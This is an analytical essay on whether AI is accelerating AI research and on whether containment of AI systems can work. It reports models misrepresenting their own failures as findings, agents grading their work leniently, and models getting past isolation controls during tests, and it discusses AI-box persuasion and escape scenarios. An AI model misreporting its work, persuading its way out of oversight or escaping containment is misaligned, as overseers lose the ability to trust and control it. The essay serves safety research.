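When METR published its assessment, Anthropic was preparing for what Chan and Huamani describe as possibly the largest stock-market flotation ever. Investors are likely to pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own development. OpenAI competes for the same money and staff, and when it announced a research intern, it said it had met one of its own goals. Both companies choose which measures to release and when.

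Anthropic also has reasons to play the acceleration down. Crossing the threshold creates work for the company and may attract regulators. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly, and warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to control it. Evidence that Anthropic's own pace had doubled makes that position more awkward. So a sceptic can't assume that the published numbers are too high. The June figures may make Claude look better than it is, but the August report understated the speed-up.

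METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free tokens and depends on companies for access. A company that dislikes an assessment could refuse the next one, which gives METR some reason to be lenient, but it openly criticised Anthropic in both of its reviews. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to obtain the full report, so that people Anthropic didn't invite could examine the evidence without the company's trade secrets being published.

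### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra estimates the uplift that would produce the doubled pace. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and only research labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now need an uplift of about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

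The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on the weight given to researchers relative to experiments. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a third of the weight in their estimate for OpenAI. With that weight, labour has to increase by the cube of the software speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Much of that range is hard to believe when staff report a twelvefold increase. Either experiments matter less than Ho and Whitfill assumed, or AI also improves the use of experiments, or progress hasn't doubled.

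Even if it has, a loop well below the threshold for onset could be responsible. Suppose Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research, R_AI, is 0.5, while staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. Each step of progress from those inputs then leads to another half step, then a quarter step, and so on, so the total approaches two steps. Progress settles at twice its old pace, and it would slow down if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

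More generally, a loop with R_AI below 1 eventually makes progress faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − R_AI)

If software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra's calculation suggests, this formula gives an R_AI of 0.60 to 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, with a 9% gain per index point where 15% is needed, also gives 0.6. These values are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that the feedback has fully built up. Under it, though, a company could double its pace and still be far from self-sustaining acceleration.

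A company that had just passed onset could show the same doubling before speeding up further. METR compared two average paces, so the comparison can't show whether progress was still accelerating during the past year. Ruling out training compute also doesn't rule out every other outside input. Anthropic may have used far more compute to run Claude agents, and if so, part of the speed-up could fade once that use levels off.

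METR found signs that AI's role could grow. Chan and Huamani report that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no compute or data bottleneck holding back progress, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but it is uncertain whether it will. If R_AI is around 0.6, Anthropic's pace should level off unless its inputs grow faster or Claude takes over more of the research. If R_AI is above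 1, the pace should keep rising even if hiring and chip purchases don't increase.

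## Evidence that outsiders can check

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind that estimate. Outsiders can still examine public benchmarks, the training records that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026, and independent tests of released models. Benchmark progress sped up in 2024, and OpenAI's training record shows a sharper change in early 2026. Agents can beat people at raising a score that someone else has defined, but they do much worse at open-ended research.

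### Task length

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR researcher David Rein discusses how to interpret such figures, including Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person that long, though it may not work for that long itself.

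METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Anthropic gives four months. Epoch AI estimates a smaller speedup, with horizons growing 40% faster from October 2024 and its own capabilities index growing 90% faster from April 2024.

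Growth can speed up without continuing to accelerate. In Anthropic's examples, the horizon was about four minutes for a Claude model from March 2024, an hour and a half for one a year later, and 12 hours for one a year after that. The horizon grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign of continued acceleration.

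The benchmark also has too few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd estimated about 40 hours, which is longer than any task in the benchmark. The result also depends heavily on the required success rate. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for a 50% success rate but only one hour for 80%. At 80%, that model was on or slightly below the existing trend.

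The 2024 speed-up is poor evidence of onset, because that year's agents could do little AI research. It coincided with the first reasoning models, which may explain it, since progress on benchmarks seems to have sped up mainly where companies concentrated their training. WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

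The same cause might explain Anthropic's more recent acceleration. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the first speedup, so the second could simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on the public index alone, but METR's unpublished evidence may rule the explanation out.

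### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss offers a way around this problem because it measures a model before reinforcement learning. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model predicts each fragment of a test text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct fragments. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of about 37%, while 0.76 means about 47%.

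*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

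That is a much bigger change than any in the benchmark trends, and reinforcement learning can't be the direct cause. But the comparison starts from an unusually slow period. As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training.

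OpenAI may therefore have been catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with compute it hadn't been able to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. At the new rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November. If half of that drop came from work done in the previous two years, counting it there would raise the old rate to about 0.051 a year and cut the new one to 0.078, making the speed-up about 1.5-fold instead of sevenfold.

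The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained on more code will predict code better even if it improves at nothing else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided fixed-text loss and scored small models on ten sets of questions instead. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters that much, some of OpenAI's drop could come from training data that more closely resembles the company's own code.

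The sample is small as well, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments after GPT-4. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the record would understate earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because the companies use different data and divide text differently. Loss also misses a lot of progress. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

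The most useful addition would be the graph Raschka asks for, which plots loss against training compute instead of time. If new models followed the old curve, more compute would explain the drop in loss. If they fell below it, methods or data must have improved, but the graph wouldn't show how much AI had contributed.

### Discoveries, revenue and chip prices

In August 2026, before the autumn's major results in mathematics, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records for signs that discoveries were accelerating. Their study, one of METR's *Notes*, covers cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Of the discoveries in these fields, only some of the algorithmic ones help to build better AI, so a rise in the other two fields would be weak evidence of onset. A rise could also be temporary. When AI first becomes able to solve a kind of problem, it can work through a backlog that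 people had left for years, and the number of discoveries then falls again.

Todd looked at revenue and chip prices. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Total growth would have sped up even if no company had changed pace, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The price of renting AI chips had also risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Either better AI or a burst of demand for coding tools could have made chips more valuable.

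### Agents that do AI research

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist to take a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. *Nature* published results from an upgraded version in March 2026. Reviewers for a workshop at a leading conference assessed three of its papers, and one scored highly enough to be accepted. So an automated system can complete the whole process, but workshop papers don't have to be important, and reviewers have little time to check them.

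In Anthropic's April 2026 project on supervising strong models, AI agents scored 97% and two researchers scored 23%, but the agents worked about ten times as many hours, so they weren't necessarily better per hour. They cost only about $22 an hour, though, and a company can run hundreds at once. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production models, so the agents hadn't necessarily learned anything that would improve the next Claude.

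In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to write and select programs, had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1% gain equals a little over three days of normal progress.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a harder test, because agents have to find a new training method instead of tuning an old one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents tried to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. None of the models had seen the paper that introduced it. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.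 Since this is a single technique, agents might do much better or worse on others.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested an AI system on whole research projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing per question to do its own research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, since they knew the problems far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

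Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from *Nature*'s publisher, reports that an AI system received grades of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 for its research. The system was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a credible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently, so it kept narrowing its claims until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused.

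Some experts thought a more restrictive harness would fix part of this, and Kapoor's team is still improving the system. Two projects are also too few to give a reliable average. But the failures are informative, because the system stopped before using all the computing it had, so more wouldn't have helped.

### Work that passes the test but not the review

In March 2026, METR asked the maintainers of software projects to judge code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test. All of the code had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. An agent that passes 90% of the tests might therefore produce acceptable code only about 45% of the time. METR notes that human feedback or more effort to get good work out of the agents could raise that figure.

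This gap helps explain why AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's early-2025 trial, even though models were already improving quickly on coding tests. The developers had to read, correct or discard what the AI wrote. The trial predates today's tools, and METR's 2026 follow-up did not produce a reliable updated figure.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

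That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the most important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet most of the requirements and still be worse than no report, because it could mislead readers.

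*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in a system meant to judge whether its successor is an improvement.

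The complete lack of passes makes the models look less capable than they are. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch AI removes each task once AI can do it, models will fail all the remaining tasks until very late. The average scores are a better guide to progress, and the leading score rose by 17 points between the two rounds.

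### Why strong scores and weak research can both be real

Models are easiest to train on problems that a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of similar problems. A score also helps the agent while it works. Suppose each of its ideas has a 5% chance of succeeding. If a program can score every attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and the agent will know which one. If nobody can tell which idea was right until months later, the agent has to pick one, and its chance of success is still 5% unless it can judge ideas in advance.

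Errors also compound over long projects. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete all ten correctly only about 11% of the time. A person who checks each step can correct the errors, so the same agent may be very useful to a researcher even if it is nearly useless alone. One commenter on Todd's essay made a similar objection to extrapolating from task length, arguing that a junior developer who can handle tasks lasting several weeks can't necessarily plan a project that lasts years. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI research projects lasting months will be automated by mid-2028, which assumes that no such barrier will prevent it.

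Choosing a research direction is harder still because it includes choosing what to measure. The agents in Anthropic's project knew what a perfect score was. A person had already decided that the problem mattered, that a small model was a reasonable substitute for a large one, and that the score measured the right thing. The decision about the small model turned out to be partly wrong, and no amount of work on the score would have revealed that. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* described the same division of labour across the industry. AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

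Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, people could do that small part of the work and leave the rest to Claude. This is a convincing case for a large uplift. But for acceleration to sustain itself, the part that people do must keep shrinking, or it will eventually limit the pace. InnovationEval also suggests that the rest of the work isn't as automatable as Anthropic implies. SDPO is a much smaller advance than the transformer, and the agents had a clear score to improve, yet they achieved less than a sixth of SDPO's gain.

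## What containment is and whether it can work in principle

As AI systems take on more of AI research, developers have to run systems whose aims they can't be sure of. Containment means limiting what such a system can reach, send out or copy, and keeping the power to stop it. Theorists have debated it for more than two decades, mostly imagining a system far more intelligent than the people containing it. Containment can't be perfect if the system is to be useful, but strong guarantees are possible for some narrow purposes.

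### The parts of containment

Containment has four parts:

- **Reach:** which networks, files, machines and tools the system can act on.
- **Output:** what the system can send out, in what form and to whom.
- **Weights:** whether anyone, including the system itself, can copy the model to hardware outside the developer's control.
- **Stopping:** whether operators can halt the system and keep it halted.

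These parts depend on one another. Switching off a computer achieves little if a copy of the system is running elsewhere, and a system with no network connection still affects the world if people act on its advice.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss containers for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. They want a container to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and to keep the testers' observations accurate, because testers who see false records might release a dangerous system. The paper lists six requirements for such a container.

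| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Developers know everything the system interacts with |
| Trustworthy records | The system can't alter its logs or what testers see of its workings |
| Reliable checks | Automatic checks halt the system if it misbehaves, and it can't remove them |
| Reproducibility | The same inputs give the same result, so testers can study odd behaviour |
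| Secure reset | Testers can return the hardware to a clean state after each test |
| Isolation | Experiments that run at the same time can't communicate |

No software available in 2016 met all six. Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a secure container mostly from existing techniques, layered so that a flaw in one would not open the whole container.

Containing a system is different from giving it safe aims. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this distinction. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by boxing it in or by setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to make the system want the right things. A container should work whatever the system's aims are, so developers can use one before they understand those aims. But containment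 doesn't improve the aims, so a misaligned system that gets out is still misaligned.

Developers learn about a system's aims and abilities mainly by testing it. Babcock and colleagues point out that even a test of whether the system is safe to test may be unsafe. A container therefore has to be able to hold a system much more intelligent than its developers expected.

### The AI-box experiments

The best-known argument against containment is that an AI far more intelligent than humans could persuade its programmers to release it. Yudkowsky made this argument in the early 2000s in debates with people who thought an AI in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers, would be safe because the programmers could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a test.

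The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours and stood to earn $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July, for not releasing the AI. Under the rules Yudkowsky later wrote down, the AI player can't offer any real reward and wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. Yudkowsky won both games. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short history, counts five games, of which the AI player won three.

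The players may reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read a winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. But because of the secrecy, no one else can judge whether the argument would work on a real operator or only in a game.

A single loss is enough to show that someone who has firmly decided to refuse can be persuaded, even by a human player. But the results don't give a useful success rate. Even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample, three wins out of five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample wasn't random, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

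Other people's games don't settle much either. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* and rewrote the rules, while *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In the comments, a reader said that a real gatekeeper could think about a request overnight and ask other people. Yudkowsky's rules forbid outside advice, let the AI player skip any such pause, and give one person sole power to release the AI. A real operator could separate the people who talk to the system from those who can release it, which would make persuasion harder, though groups make bad decisions too.

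### Why a useful system can't be leakproof

The philosopher David Chalmers argued more generally in 2010 that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He suggested creating the first advanced AI systems in a simulated world, where they could act freely without acting on ours. But people have to observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe can influence them. Developers would also have to keep information from leaking in, because a system that knew a lot about people could predict how its observers would react. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because they learn from an enormous body of human writing.

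*On Controllability of AI* cites Chalmers as an example of a general consensus that confinement can't last. Chalmers did think a superintelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, but he still recommended confining earlier systems to simulated worlds as a precaution.

Every container involves a trade-off between usefulness and safety, because a system that affects nothing is useless, and every useful output is a channel through which the system can influence the world. One measure of a channel's size is the number of different messages it can carry. A yes-or-no answer allows two messages, 20 such answers allow about a million, and a page of prose allows more than anyone could list. The number of those messages the system is free to choose between matters even more for safety. For example, "Is 91 a prime number?" has only one correct answer, so a system that can send only correct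 answers can choose only whether to reply.

Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how much it hinders development or use of the system. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy containment, such as restricting the system to a few multiple-choice answers, severely reduces its usefulness. They considered light containment enough for the research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

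### Proofs for a mechanical checker

The safest useful output may be a mathematical proof that no person reads. People state a theorem in a formal language, the AI system writes a proof, and a simple program checks every step. The checker then discards the proof and reports only whether it was valid. The main argument for this design, made in *Provably safe systems* (2023), is that a checker can validate a proof regardless of the aims of the system that wrote it.

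Mathematicians relied on such a checker in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge released the proof only as code for the proof checker Lean, with a four-page note instead of a paper. According to the Chinese news report *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026), the code runs to about 17 million lines, and a written version of more than 250,000 pages was too long to publish. A day later, before mathematicians had time to understand the proof, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library announced that it was correct.

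They had confirmed that:

1. the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was right
2. the code compiled without errors
3. the code proved exactly that statement
4. several independently written checkers accepted the reasoning.

Two of these checks concern what the theorem means. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, explains why they are needed. Lean relies on a tiny trusted program to check proofs, but a valid proof can still prove the wrong theorem if someone translated the question into Lean badly.

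Alpöge published all the code, so this wasn't containment. A strict container would have released only one bit. Mathematicians would have learned that the hypothesis was true but not why, and the explanation is much of what they want from a proof.

*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, a forum post, argues that such systems are useful but notes that they can still choose whether to answer and how long to take. Releasing every result at a fixed time deals with the timing. Withheld answers are harder to deal with, because a hidden proof looks the same as a failure to find one, and a system could influence what people do next by choosing which questions to answer. Developers could commit to their questions in advance, but they would then be less able to use what they learned.

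The post also proposes a way to get more than single bits from the system. In an interactive proof, the checker questions the system repeatedly and uses secret random numbers, so a false claim will almost certainly fail. A checker with modest computing power can thus verify answers to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution took. The checker could then obtain a whole design through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the only acceptable answer is the shortest valid design, with ties broken alphabetically, the system cannot choose what the design contains.

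The design could still be dangerous if the specification left something out. People also have to write the specification in mathematical form, and nobody knows how to do that for most of what we want from AI.

### Prose and software

A system that answers questions in prose is useful for far more purposes, but it has much more freedom in what it says. If a hospital asks how to reduce infections, thousands of answers would be reasonable. The system chooses one, and a person has to judge it.

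In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed question-answering systems, which they called oracles. Armstrong (2013) describes oracles as "not particularly safe", because people could fall for traps or manipulation, or come to depend on the system. He still considers them "strictly safer" than AI systems with general freedom to act, and suggests further precautions. This advantage depends on people checking the advice before they follow it, because an oracle whose advice is followed automatically has nearly as much influence as a system that acts for itself.

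Babcock and colleagues would not allow two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. At a higher level, they would handle even its log files with great care. They don't specify either level. Developers would have to estimate a system's intelligence from the tests that the container is supposed to make safe.

Software is harder to contain than prose because a program keeps acting after it leaves the container. It can use whatever access people give it, and few users will read every line of its code. Users can run it in a separate container or require a machine-checked proof that it has some property, such as never changing files outside one folder. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that formal verification works for an enormous amount of software, although no automatic method works for every statement.

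A proof about a program's behavior covers only the property that someone wrote down. A program proven to leave other files alone might still produce false results. This is especially a problem for recursive self-improvement, where the software includes code for training the next model and nobody can fully specify a good successor.

### The proof that no general test for harm exists

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it would cause harm. Such a program would have let developers avoid this case-by-case work.

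The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. If there were one, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a general test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

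1. Suppose that a procedure, Harm(R, D), always gives a correct answer to whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so it causes harm if T stops and causes none if T runs forever.
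4. The answer that Harm gives about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and can take at least one harmful action. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Because that strategy would need Harm, they conclude that nobody can compute a general solution to containment.

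### What the proof leaves possible

The mathematics is sound, but it has less bearing on containment than the paper's title suggests. The main objection comes from *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The proof shows that no procedure works for all programs, but developers need guarantees about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Anyone can predict what a program that prints one sentence and stops will do, and researchers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

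Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that guarantees for restricted programs don't help here, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a fair argument against verifying the whole machine, but a guarantee can apply to the container instead. In the proof-checking design, developers have to verify the checker and the barrier around the system, while the system itself can be completely unpredictable.

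The theorem's definition of containment is also very demanding, since the strategy must allow every action that isn't harmful. Without that requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A filter that blocks every program lacking a proof of safety would never let a harmful one through, as long as its definition of harm was right, but it would also block many harmless programs. The theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program while allowing every harmless one, which is a mathematical version of the usefulness trade-off.

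The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called containment impossible in principle, but the 2021 version limits this claim to "total containment" and accepts that approximate solutions may work, with an error rate that is at best tiny but never zero. *On Controllability of AI* is pessimistic about containment in general, but it also notes that the impossibility proof covers only arbitrary programs.

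Real computers also differ from Turing's idealised machine, which has unlimited memory and time. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so if it returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat itself forever. This makes the halting problem solvable in theory for real machines, but it helps very little in practice, because 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable for practical reasons like this, even though the theorem doesn't make them so.

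Defining harm is a bigger practical obstacle than undecidability. In the proof, harm is a single labelled instruction, so anyone can tell whether the program has reached it. Nobody can define real-world harm as precisely. Developers can prove that a program never opens a network connection, because they can define that exactly, but they can't prove that its advice will never hurt anyone.

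## How self-improvement changes containment

A company whose AI does AI research has to contain a series of systems, each of which helps make the next. This is harder than containing a single finished system, the case containment theorists have mostly considered. The company also has to give its systems enough access to do useful work.

The argument that self-improvement erodes containment has six premises:

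1. Developers test a container against models of a certain ability.
2. The loop produces more capable models before the next test.
3. Models that do research need code, compute and data that tight isolation would deny them.
4. They help to build their successors, and perhaps the safeguards as well.
5. Flaws in one model can therefore pass to the next.
6. People understand less of the research as they do less of it.

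If these claims are true, a container has to keep improving to stay as safe as it was. It may still hold, since developers can respond to each of these problems.

Containment already fails sometimes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal security tests in 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. These cases are evidence of how reliable containment is now, but they don't show how a fast self-improvement loop would affect it.

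### A review every three months

When a container passes a test, developers learn that it held particular models under particular conditions. They can add a margin by testing it against stronger attackers, such as human experts or a team of models working together. The margin lasts until the contained models become more capable than those attackers, which happens sooner when progress is faster.

Take a company that reviews its containment every three months. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, software quality grows between reviews by a factor of

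2^(3/4.5) ≈ 1.59

At ten times that pace, quality doubles every 0.45 months, and the factor becomes

2^(3/0.45) ≈ 102

Each three-month gap between reviews would then contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The company would have to hold a review every nine days to keep the growth between reviews at 1.59-fold.

The doubling time measures training efficiency, so with 102 times the software quality, the company could reach the same ability with about 1% of the training compute, or get as much from its existing compute as it once would have from 102 times as much. This doesn't make the system 102 times as intelligent or dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much efficiency adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index implies that models would gain about 3 points between reviews at the normal pace and about 30 at the fast one, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7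 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Extending the estimate this far is risky, but it suggests that at the fast pace, reviewers would face a system several generations ahead of the one they last tested.

The danger also depends on the kind of improvement. If the whole gain made models cheaper to run, the company could run a hundred times as many copies of an equally capable model, which would mainly strain its monitoring. A much smaller gain could be worse if it gave a model the one skill it needed to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale.

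A company can avoid the problem by holding a review each time its models improve by a set amount, rather than on fixed dates, but the reviews then limit how fast the loop can run. If a company works at ten times today's pace for nine days and then stops for a two-week review, it makes about 91 days' worth of progress every 23 days, which is four times today's pace. A competitor that skipped the reviews would move two and a half times as fast, so companies would be strongly tempted to skip them.

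Safeguards can improve quickly too. Chan and colleagues think that threats and defences could keep pace with each other in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, though slow human procedures may still hold defenders back.

### What a research system has to reach

A system that improves AI has to read and change training code, launch experiments and examine the results, so it needs wider access than a system that proves theorems, which can work behind a very narrow channel. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, shows how isolation loosens as a company starts using a model. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages.

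| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The company offers it widely to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

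OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment, which here means making the model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm during research on its own, so it trains frontier models behind several barriers and without live internet access. Once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this added access as a major change in risk, and it happens before the model's public release.

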